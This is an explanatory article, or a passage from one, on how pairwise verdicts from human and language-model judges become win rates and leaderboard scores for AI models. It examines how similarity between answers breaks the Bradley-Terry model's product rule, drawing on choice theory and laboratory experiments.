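# Context and similarity effects in pairwise judging of AI model outputs

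## How paired judgments of AI answers become win rates and scores

Pairwise judging evaluates AI language models by showing a judge, either a person or another language model, two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Developers collect thousands or millions of these verdicts and turn them into win rates and scores, which they use to rank chatbots and to train new ones on human preferences. The usual methods assume that a verdict depends only on how good each answer is. Psychologists and economists have known since the 1960s of choices that break this assumption, because people split more evenly between dissimilar options than between similar ones. If the same is true of AI answers, a win rate depends on how similar the two answers are as well as which is better.

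### A single comparison

The best-known source of human verdicts is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site asks for a comparison instead of a score because a large and changing public has no common grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The site more often pairs models of similar performance, where the outcome is least certain.

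A language model can judge the answers instead of a visitor. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave a judge model the question and both answers and told it to pick the better one or declare a tie. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also considered having the judge score one answer at a time, which is simpler, but these scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

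### Three uses of the verdicts

The most direct use of paired judgments is to calculate a head-to-head win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins against a particular opponent. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) counted 7,797 Chatbot Arena votes in which the visitor chose either Llama 3 70B or Llama 3 8B, a large and a small model from Meta. The larger model won 64.7% of them. Calculating a win rate requires no statistical model, but the result covers only one pair. The 129 models in the paper's main data set make 8,256 possible pairs, and only 2,650 of those had at least 50 votes with a winner.

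Automatic benchmarks avoid comparing every pair of systems by comparing each system with one fixed baseline. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions. For each one, the tested system and the baseline write an answer, and a judge model gives the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate as the average of these probabilities, times 100. The baseline scores 50 against itself, and swapping the two systems turns a win rate of 30 into 70. In their version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

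Arena-Hard follows the same plan with 500 harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) drew from Chatbot Arena in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow loss does. Testing one model took 1,000 judgments and cost about $20.

Win rates against a shared baseline can be used to rank systems whose answers have never been compared with each other. A system that wins 40% of its comparisons with the baseline ranks above one that wins 33%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge model compare 20 systems in every pairing and found that the ranking depended on which system served as the baseline.

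The last use of paired judgments is to fit scores to many pairs at once, so that each system's score depends on its results against all its opponents. Chatbot Arena does this for its leaderboard. Developers use a related method to fit reward models, which are networks that assign a score to an answer. They fit the network to pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one, then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

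Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast Chatbot Arena with reward modelling in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Chatbot Arena scores whole models, and its 130 models averaged more than 26,000 matches each. Reward modelling scores individual answers to a prompt, and each answer is typically compared with just one other, once. A single comparison isn't enough to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the network has to predict the score from the text. A regularity in Arena votes therefore need not carry over to reward models, even though both use the same formula.

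### The Bradley-Terry model and the product rule

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system one score, s, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and that chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

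Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of how often the site served that pair, so that pairs with many votes do not dominate. They note that the fit yields valid confidence intervals even if the formula is wrong. Those intervals show how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but not whether one score per system describes certain pairs badly.

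Leaderboards usually put the scores on the Elo scale used in chess. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led Arena's overall board in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1527 and 1520 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The seven-point gap implies that the first should beat the second in 51% of decided votes. The leader should beat the model in 22nd place, which had 1488 points, about 56% of the time. When so many models are this close, a small systematic error in the implied odds can be as large as the differences readers care about.

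The formula has a consequence that makes it testable. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B come out as exp(s(A) − s(B)). For a third system C,

odds(A over C) = exp(s(A) − s(C)) = exp(s(A) − s(B)) × exp(s(B) − s(C)) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

This is the product rule. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 70% of its comparisons with C:

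| Pair | Win rate | Odds | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| B over C | 70% | 2.33 | 147 |
| A over C, by the product rule | 77.8% | 3.50 | 218 |

The first two rows determine the third. If judges then prefer A to C only 72% of the time, the odds are 2.57 instead of 3.50, and no set of three scores reproduces all three win rates. A still beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so there is no cycle. Xu and colleagues distinguish this milder failure from a cycle. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, they found the milder failure but no cycles among the win rates of their 20 systems. The product rule is the two-option form of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

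Bakshi and colleagues used the two Llama models' results against the same other opponents to calculate that the larger should beat the smaller 60.3% of the time, but visitors chose it 64.7% of the time when the two were compared directly. The direct figure comes from 7,797 votes and has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance in those votes is unlikely to explain the gap.

Comparisons with a single baseline cannot expose such a failure. Each system has one win rate and one score, so the fit reproduces every win rate exactly, whatever the judge does. The product rule is needed when someone uses the table to compare two systems with each other. On AlpacaEval's length-adjusted list, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 40.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, and Mistral Large had 32.7%. If the product rule holds, dividing the odds gives Opus a win rate of about 58% over Mistral Large.

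### Ties

The formula above does not account for ties, which are common. In Bakshi and colleagues' Arena data, ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of one model. An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* counts ties as half-wins and excludes "both are bad" votes.

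The choice changes the result. Take two pairs of systems with 100 votes each:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 45, 15, 40 | 60, 20, 20 |
| Win rate, ties dropped | 75% | 75% |
| Win rate, ties as half wins | 65% | 70% |

When judges pick a winner, they favour the stronger system three to one in both pairs. Counting ties as half wins makes the first pair look closer only because it has more ties. Dropping ties removes that distortion but loses information, since a tie is still evidence about the two answers.

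The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a way to keep the ties in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, give it in a compact form. Write α for a system's strength, which is exp(s) in the notation above. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = α(A) : α(B) : δ × √(α(A) × α(B)),

and dividing each by the sum of the three gives the probabilities themselves. The number δ sets how common ties are. Between equally strong systems the chance of a tie is δ / (2 + δ), and it falls as the strengths move apart. Among votes with a winner, A's share is α(A) / (α(A) + α(B)), exactly as in Bradley-Terry. Davidson wanted this property because it respects Luce's axiom. An earlier tie model by Rao and Kupper lacks it, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains.

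In the example, both pairs have strengths in the ratio 3 to 1, but δ is 1.54 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Davidson's original model allows only one δ for all pairs, so a pair with unusually many ties still looks closer in strength than its decided votes suggest. Bakshi and colleagues let δ differ between kinds of pair, so they can ask separately whether judges call a tie more often and whether they favor one answer more strongly when they do choose.

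### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then showed judge models each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. This was a hard test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. These judges are old, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that order still affects recent judges that read both images and text, some much more than others.

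The standard remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times and otherwise record a tie. Xu and colleagues average the two verdicts. AlpacaEval instead randomises the order and relies on many comparisons to balance out its effect. None of these methods recovers the verdict of an unbiased judge. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of cases and otherwise prefers A 75% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being shown first, but it gives A a win rate of 70%, which is closer to even than the judge's 75% preference. If position sways a judge most when two answers are nearly the same, as Zheng and colleagues suspected, this shift is largest for similar pairs and can hide a sharp preference between them.

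### Close in quality, or alike in content

Writers on evaluation use "similar" in two senses. Xu and colleagues use it for systems that perform about equally well. They report that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% of instructions for three systems of clearly different strength, and on 8% for three of nearly equal strength. This finding concerns the quality gap, which is how much better one option is than the other on the judge's own scale. The similarity that matters for the theory of choice is likeness in wording, format or meaning, regardless of the quality gap.

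Answers can be similar in content without being close in quality, and vice versa. Two proofs may match line for line until one drops a minus sign, which makes it far worse. A rhymed poem and a short story may serve a request for a birthday message equally well but share hardly a phrase. In practice, the two kinds of similarity often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Li and colleagues' example of models of similar quality is different checkpoints from the same training run, which are also likely to write alike. A near-even vote between two such models may mean only that neither is much better.

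In the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate between two systems depends only on the gap between their scores. The model therefore predicts the same win rate for two near-copies as for two systems that write quite differently, if the gap is the same. To test whether similarity of content affects verdicts when the quality gap is held fixed, an analyst needs an estimate of each gap that does not come from the votes being tested, such as the two systems' results against other opponents, and a measure of similarity that does not come from any votes.

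Any effect of similarity between two answers would differ in kind from the familiar biases, which favour one answer over the other. AlpacaEval's judge, for example, tends to pick longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for detailed answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. Two answers are equally similar to each other, so similarity cannot favour either one. It can only move the win rate towards or away from 50%, by changing how steeply the odds of winning rise with the quality gap, which choice researchers would call the decisiveness of the comparison.

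A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, though they had too little data to be sure. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats this bias as a separate problem. It concerns the similarity between one answer and the judge's own output, and it can arise whether or not the two answers being compared are similar to each other.

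## What choice theory predicts for similar and dissimilar options

Psychologists and economists have several models of how similarity affects choice. Most predict that people choose more decisively between similar options than between dissimilar ones with the same quality gap, though for different reasons. A model of limited attention can predict the opposite. When judges have different tastes, their pooled votes can also be more decisive for similar options, even if similarity doesn't make any individual judge more decisive.

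### Luce's axiom and Debreu's objection

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in 1959 for menus of any size, a menu being the set of options that a judge sees at one time. Whatever else is on the menu, the odds between two options stay the same. If every option has some chance of winning, the axiom amounts to a formula. Each option i has a positive value v(i), and

P(i wins) = v(i) / (sum of the values of all options on the menu).

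With two options and v = exp(s), this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the axiom held for AI answers, a leaderboard's scores would predict votes on sets of three or ten answers, not only on pairs.

In 1977 Luce defended his choice axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", meaning that it sets a standard for consistent choice as well as describing behaviour. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports this view by proving that the axiom combines two requirements. A consistent ranking must narrow the menu, and the choice probabilities among the remaining options must follow an ordinary rule of conditional probability.

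The economist Gérard Debreu had already objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example in which the chooser seems sensible. As *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells it, a music lover can choose a recording of a Debussy quartet or one of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. Suppose he picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven and has no preference between the conductors. The Debussy then has a value of 1.5 and each Beethoven a value of 1. When all three records are available, the axiom gives the Debussy a 1.5/3.5, or 43%, chance of being chosen and the two Beethovens a combined 57%. Adding the second Beethoven recording would therefore make him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, even though he prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven recording. It is more natural to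 expect the Debussy to stay near 60% and the two Beethovens to share the rest.

Later versions of the example use buses instead of records. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine a traveller who takes a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the bus's colour. Offered three buses of different colours and the train, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. The odds of a given bus over the train fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Under the axiom, the odds would stay at 1.5 and the traveller would take the train only 18% of the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky named this pattern the similarity effect. When a near-copy is added, meaning an option that shares most of its features with another, it takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) addresses the same failure in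 neural networks that pick from a list of options. The failure occurs there because softmax, the function that turns the networks' scores into probabilities, is Luce's formula.

Gul and his co-authors add that what counts as a duplicate depends on the chooser. To a traveller who cares only about colour, it doesn't matter that two options are both buses. Likewise, two AI answers that give the same facts in different tones may seem nearly identical to one judge and quite different to another.

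Debreu's two Beethovens are equally good, so a listener choosing between them picks each half the time whether or not the axiom holds. His example therefore doesn't show what happens when one near-copy is slightly better than the other. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, recounts a story by the statistician L. J. Savage that covers this case. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. But when choosing between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. Suppose the better bicycle beats the plain one 95% of the time, and a choice between the plain one and the pony is even. The product rule then implies that the better bicycle should also beat the pony 95% of the time, even though the child cannot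 decide between them.

### The decisiveness multiplier

One way to allow for the child's behaviour is to let the same quality gap count for more in some pairs than in others. Write

logit P(i beats j) = k(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)),

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The multiplier k measures the decisiveness of the pair. At k = 1 the formula is Bradley-Terry. Above 1, verdicts are more lopsided than the scores imply, and below 1 they are closer to even.

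Multiplying every k by the same number and dividing every score by it leaves the win rates unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the k values matter. Bakshi and colleagues therefore set k = 1 for pairs of unrelated models and estimate one k for each kind of related pair. Their main estimate for two versions of the same model is 1.37.

The multiplier acts on log-odds, not percentages. At k = 1.37, a win rate of 55% becomes 57%, 70% becomes 76%, and 90% becomes 95%. A 50% win rate doesn't change because its log-odds are zero. Pairs of equal quality therefore provide no information about k, and nearly equal pairs provide little.

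### Thurstone's model and correlated noise

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published a model in 1927 from which k can be derived. In this model, a judge's impression of an option is its true score plus noise, U(i) = s(i) + ε(i), and the judge picks the option with the higher impression. Suppose the noise is normal, with the same variance σ² for every option and a correlation ρ between the noise of i and that of j. The difference between the two impressions then has mean s(i) − s(j) and variance

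σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Option i wins when this difference is positive, so

P(i beats j) = Φ( (s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks, and the same quality gap spans more standard deviations. Compared with a reference pair whose noise has correlation ρ₀, the gap counts for more by a factor of

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

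Shared noise cancels when a judge compares two answers. A judge who happens to be tired of bullet points will mark down two bulleted answers equally, so the mood won't affect which one wins. If the judge compares a bulleted answer with an essay, the mood counts against only the bulleted one. Near-copies share most of their quirks, so most of the noise cancels and the verdict depends on the few details that differ.

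For k = 1.37, 1 − ρ is 1/1.37² = 0.53 times 1 − ρ₀. If the noise for unrelated pairs is uncorrelated (ρ₀ = 0), ρ is about 0.47. Unrelated models probably share some quirks too, since their makers use overlapping data and methods, and with ρ₀ = 0.3, ρ rises to 0.63. These correlations are approximate because Thurstone's model uses the normal curve, while k multiplies log-odds, which correspond to the logistic curve. The difference is small, and the 55% and 70% win rates still become 57% and 76% when calculated with the normal curve.

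The product rule fails when correlations are unequal. Suppose an old version of a model and an unrelated rival are equally good, and the new version beats the rival 70% of the time. The product rule implies that the new version also beats the old one 70% of the time. With k = 1.37 for the two versions, the figure is 76%.

Thurstone's model can also account for ties, if judges call a tie whenever two impressions differ by less than some threshold. If the quality gap and the threshold each equal half of σ and the noise is uncorrelated, judges call a tie 26% of the time, and the better option wins 68% of the decided votes. With ρ = 0.47, ties rise to 33% and the better option's share of decided votes rises to 75%. Higher correlation between near-copies therefore produces both more ties and more lopsided decided votes. Davidson's tie model does not link these two effects, and increasing k alone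 in that model makes ties slightly rarer.

### The nested logit

Economists usually handle Debreu's objection with the nested logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. The analyst sorts the options into groups, or nests, and gives each nest a dissimilarity parameter λ between 0 and 1. A low λ means that the options in the nest are close substitutes. When a menu holds just two options from the same nest, the model reduces to

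P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)) / λ)).

This is the multiplier formula again, with k = 1/λ, so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a λ of 0.73. The nested logit also models correlated noise, but its noise distribution has a different shape from Thurstone's. The correlation within a nest is 1 − λ², which is again 0.47 for λ = 0.73.

Unlike a bare multiplier, the nested logit also makes a prediction for larger menus. A nest competes with outside options as if it were one option with the weight

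(sum of exp(s/λ) over its members)^λ.

In a menu of two near-copies and an outsider, all with a score of zero, the nest of near-copies has a weight of 2^λ and the outsider has a weight of 1. At λ = 1, the outsider wins a third of the votes, as under Luce's axiom. As λ approaches 0, its share approaches half, which is Debreu's case of perfect duplicates. At λ = 0.73, it wins 38% and each near-copy wins 31%. An effect that raises a pairwise win rate from 70% to 76% would raise the outsider's share by only four or five percentage points, so an experiment on three-answer menus needs many judgments to detect it.

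Nests can sit inside other nests. Bakshi and colleagues place versions of a model within a generation, and generations within a lab. The nested logit is then consistent only if λ does not rise as models become more closely related, so k must be at least as large for two versions as for two sizes of one generation, and at least as large for two sizes as for two models that share only a lab. Similarity between texts need not follow this tree, since two labs may train their models to write in much the same style. In that case, a k that depends on measured similarity is a useful description of pairs, but it does not come from a nested logit and gives no prediction for larger menus.

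### Moderate utility and three kinds of transitivity

He and Natenzon show that Thurstone's model with correlated noise, the nested logit and several others are all special cases of one formula, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976 under the name moderate utility:

P(i beats j) = F( (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i,j) ).

Here u is the quality of an option, d is a distance between the two options, and F is any increasing curve that gives 50% when the quality gap is zero. The distance d corresponds to 1/k. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions in Thurstone's model, and λ within a nest and 1 between nests in the nested logit.

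Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, fits the formula too. Each option is a set of weighted features, and the judge decides using only the features that the two options don't share. The chance that i wins is the total weight of the features only i has, divided by the total weight of all the features the two don't share. Suppose one answer has features worth 12 in total and the other has features worth 11. If they share features worth 10, the better answer has 2 of its own and the other has 1, so the better one wins 2/3 of the time. If they share nothing, it wins 12/23 of the time, or about 52%, although the quality gap is still 1.

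Since d must be a true distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how badly the product rule can fail. Suppose A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C. The quality gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, and by the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios, so A's win rate against C cannot fall below the lower of the other two win rates.

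He and Natenzon call a slightly stricter form of this condition moderate transitivity, and prove that a set of win rates fits the moderate utility formula if and only if it meets the condition. It lies between two better-known ones. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the requirements for A against C are:

| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
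| Moderate transitivity | above 60% |
| Strong transitivity | above 80% |
| Product rule | 86% |

Strong transitivity holds for any model that gives each option one value and computes the win rate from the two values alone, whatever the shape of the curve. When strong transitivity fails, replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with another will not help. In the example of the two versions and the rival, the new version beats the old one 76% of the time, the old one is even with the rival, and the new one beats the rival 70% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because 70% is less than 76%, but moderate transitivity holds.

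Moderate utility is still restrictive: with five options, it allows fewer than one in seventeen of the win-rate orderings that weak transitivity allows. But it doesn't identify what the distance consists of. The win rates of the two versions and the rival imply that the versions are closer to each other than the new one is to the rival, but this closeness might come from wording, meaning or something that no measure of text captures. He and Natenzon leave it to evidence in each application to settle how distance relates to observable features. Their formula covers only pairs, and they leave larger menus for later work.

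### Tradeoffs and dominance

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that dissimilar options are hard to compare because the chooser has to weigh advantages on some features against disadvantages on others. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, since the monthly fees hardly differ. To compare the first plan with one at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte, the customer has to do some arithmetic.

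For options with several features, they define the ease of a comparison as an increasing function of

(difference in total value) / (sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their signs).

One of their examples has three features of equal weight. Option x scores 10, 7 and 9, and option y scores 3, 15 and 5. The totals are 26 and 23, a gap of 3, but the features differ by 7, 8 and 4, which sum to 19. The ratio of the gap to this sum is 0.16. If x instead scores 3, 14 and 9, its total is still 26, but its features differ from y's by only 0, 1 and 4. The ratio rises to 0.6, so the model predicts that people will pick the better option more reliably.

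The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, which is called dominance. An answer that is more accurate, clearer and better organised than its rival should be easy to pick, even if the two texts have little in common. On this account, dissimilar answers are hard to judge when each is better on some features and worse on others. Similar wording would predict decisive judgments only because similar texts usually involve fewer of these tradeoffs.

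The ratio is also 1 when one answer dominates another by only a tiny advantage. If two answers are identical except that one corrects an error, the measure treats them as just as easy to compare as two answers where one is better throughout. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure ignores how obvious the dominance is. This is a serious omission for long AI answers, because a judge may never notice the error.

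In larger menus, their model can reverse the similarity effect. Suppose a judge cannot tell how x compares with either y or z, but can see that y is better than z. The judge then has evidence in favour of y but none about x, and leans towards y. Adding z, a near-copy of y that is clearly worse, therefore helps y against x. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. In Debreu's example, by contrast, the near-copies are equally good, and each takes votes from the other. In Thurstone's model and the nested logit, adding an option never increases another option's share of the votes, so neither model can produce a decoy effect that raises y's share above what it would be without z.

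### Limited attention

How obvious a difference is takes centre stage in Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information for it. The resulting model sets

logit P(i beats j) = η + β × Δ.

Δ is the quality gap that the judge would see after careful study. The attention multiplier β is zero or more, and it is low when the relevant evidence is hard to find. The term η captures any preference unrelated to the gap, such as position bias. If η is zero, β has the same place in the formula as k.

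Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the answers are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much better but the judge is unlikely to notice why. A 55% win rate, with log-odds of 0.2, could come from a quality gap (Δ) of 0.2 at full attention (β = 1), or from a gap of 2 at β = 0.1. In the second case, an attentive judge would pick the better answer 88% of the time, but Bradley-Terry treats both as a small gap. The two cases can't be told apart from votes alone, because the win rate depends only on the product of β and Δ. Even if β is known, it takes many more votes to find out which answer is better when attention is low. For small gaps, halving β roughly quadruples the number required.

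β causes problems only when it varies between pairs, because a constant β just rescales the scores. Xing doesn't tie β to the similarity of the two answers, but Bakshi and colleagues naturally infer that judgments should look less decisive when the answers are hard to tell apart. Two proofs that differ by one minus sign would then have a low β, and k for near-copies would fall below 1, whereas correlated noise predicts a k above 1.

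This inference is weak for two reasons. First, similarity can also make a difference easier to find, since a judge can line up two nearly identical texts and see where they differ. Second, the scores in the multiplier formula also come from votes. If judges miss the faulty minus sign in every comparison, the flawed model's score will be too high everywhere, its estimated gap to its near-copy will be small, and k will stay at 1. A hidden flaw lowers k only if judges overlook it more often beside a near-copy than beside other answers. An estimate of k above 1 for near-copies would be evidence that this doesn't typically happen, but it wouldn't rule out that judges miss important flaws.

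### Differing tastes

All of these accounts describe a single judge, but votes usually come from many. A 60% win rate for A may mean that each judge picks A 60% of the time or that 60% of judges always pick A. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses an experiment on snack foods to show how the second case can look like a similarity effect. In the pooled choices, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last pair. The pooled results make it look as though people found the two chocolate snacks easy to compare and had trouble comparing chocolate with fruit.

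A population in which everyone finds every comparison easy and chooses by a fixed ranking would also produce these figures. Suppose 58% of people rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks, and 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's. Another 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's, and the remaining 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat. These rankings reproduce all three win rates. People in this population disagree much more about chocolate versus fruit than about the two chocolates.

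Thurstone's formula also describes this population if ε stands for the personal taste of a randomly chosen voter. A voter who likes chocolate values both chocolate snacks more, so this taste cancels out when the two are compared. Correlated noise and differing tastes therefore have the same mathematics, and estimating k cannot show which explanation is right. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting how the same public will vote, but it does matter for interpreting a near-even result between two dissimilar systems. Judges may be unable to tell which system is better, or they may have clear preferences that differ from one judge to another.

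Some patterns can distinguish differences in taste from difficulty in comparing options. If each person has a fixed ranking, and A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A must beat C at least 80% of the time, because at most 20% of people can disagree with either of the first two verdicts. Si shows that A's win rate over C could not be 60% even if each person's choices were partly random, so long as they depended only on how far apart in quality that person considered the two options. Difficulty in comparing A with C could explain a 60% rate. Differences in taste can explain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but moderate utility cannot. The most direct test is to ask the same judge the same question repeatedly, but on Chatbot Arena each prompt gets only one verdict.

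Using a single language model as the judge does not remove the problem, because prompts can differ just as people do. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, and two near-copies are strong on those and weak on the rest. On coding prompts, each near-copy has a Luce value of 3 and an outsider has 1. On the others, the values are 1 and 3. In pairwise comparisons across all prompts, the outsider beats either near-copy half the time. When the judge chooses among all three answers, Luce's formula gives the outsider 14% of the votes on coding prompts and 60% on the others, for an average of 37%, while each near-copy averages 31%. The near-copies seem to take votes from each other, even though the judge follows Luce's axiom on every prompt. An experimenter can rule this out by comparing the odds within each prompt before averaging.

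The table gives each theory's predictions for near-copies, compared with dissimilar options that have the same quality gap. The models of tradeoffs and attention do not cover ties, so those two entries assume that judges call a tie when they cannot see a winner.

| Theory | Verdicts in pairs | Ties | Effect of adding a near-copy to a menu of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | Equally decisive | Equally common, in Davidson's original model | Takes votes from both options in proportion |
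| Correlated noise | More decisive | More common when the gap is small | Takes votes mainly from its twin |
| Nested logit | More decisive, with k = 1/λ | No prediction | Takes votes mainly from its twin |
| Moderate utility | More decisive if the distance is shorter | No prediction | No prediction |
| Tradeoffs and dominance | More decisive | Less common | Helps its twin if it is clearly worse |
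| Limited attention | Less decisive if the differences are harder to notice | More common if the differences are harder to notice | No prediction |
| Differing tastes | More decisive in pooled votes | More common when the gap is small | Takes votes mainly from its twin in pooled votes, but not within one judge or prompt |

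## Laboratory experiments on similarity in human choice

Psychologists and economists have tested these predictions with rectangles, lotteries, celebrities and consumer goods. The most informative experiments hold the quality gap between two options fixed and change only how similar they are.

### Choices between two options

In 1969, Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Area gives each question a correct answer, so the experimenters knew the quality gap exactly. For three of the rectangles, He and Natenzon reproduce the results. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time when comparing them. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% against the one with a different shape.

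The difference in area is the same in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry predicts the same win rate for both. On the log-odds scale, the inmates were 2.4 times as decisive when the shapes were similar. Bakshi and colleagues estimate a much smaller ratio, 1.37, for two versions of an AI model. In Thurstone's model, if the noise for the two different shapes is uncorrelated, the noise for the two similar shapes has a correlation of about 0.82.

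A 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found the same pattern with money. They recorded thousands of choices by 21 male undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. For each student, they first adjusted a safe lottery and a risky lottery until he was roughly indifferent between them. They then introduced other lotteries, including one that was better than the safe lottery in every respect. The students chose it 95% of the time against the safe lottery but 78% of the time against the risky one. Another was worse than the safe lottery in every respect. The safe lottery beat it 96% of the time, while the risky lottery beat it only 67% of the time. The implied multipliers are 2.3 and 4.5. In both cases, however, only the similar pair had one option that dominated the other, so the experiment can't separate similarity from dominance.

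Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reanalysed several older data sets in 1994 to explain such results. They argued that when two options are alike on one attribute, people give more weight to the attributes that differ. If two jobs pay about the same, for example, the length of the commute matters more. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, illustrate the argument with three gambles that have almost the same average payout:

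- A: a 29% chance of $3
- B: a 5% chance of $17.50
- C: a 9% chance of $9.70

Participants preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time, but A to C only 51% of the time. According to Mellers and Biagini, B's larger prize makes it look much better than C because the two gambles have similar chances of winning. The pattern was the same whether or not the experimenters paid out the winnings. These percentages are less direct than those for the rectangles and lotteries because participants rated how strongly they preferred one gamble, and the reviewers converted the ratings into choice proportions.

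In each of these cases, the product rule predicts a more lopsided result than people produced:

| Options A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C, by the product rule | A over C, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 85% | 50% | 85% | 67% |
| Improved safe lottery, safe lottery, risky lottery | 95% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| Risky lottery, safe lottery, worsened safe lottery | 50% | 96% | 96% | 67% |
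| The three gambles above | 59% | 72% | 79% | 51% |

Every row also violates strong transitivity, so replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with another would not help. The first three rows satisfy moderate transitivity, but the gambles narrowly violate it, because 51% is below 59%.

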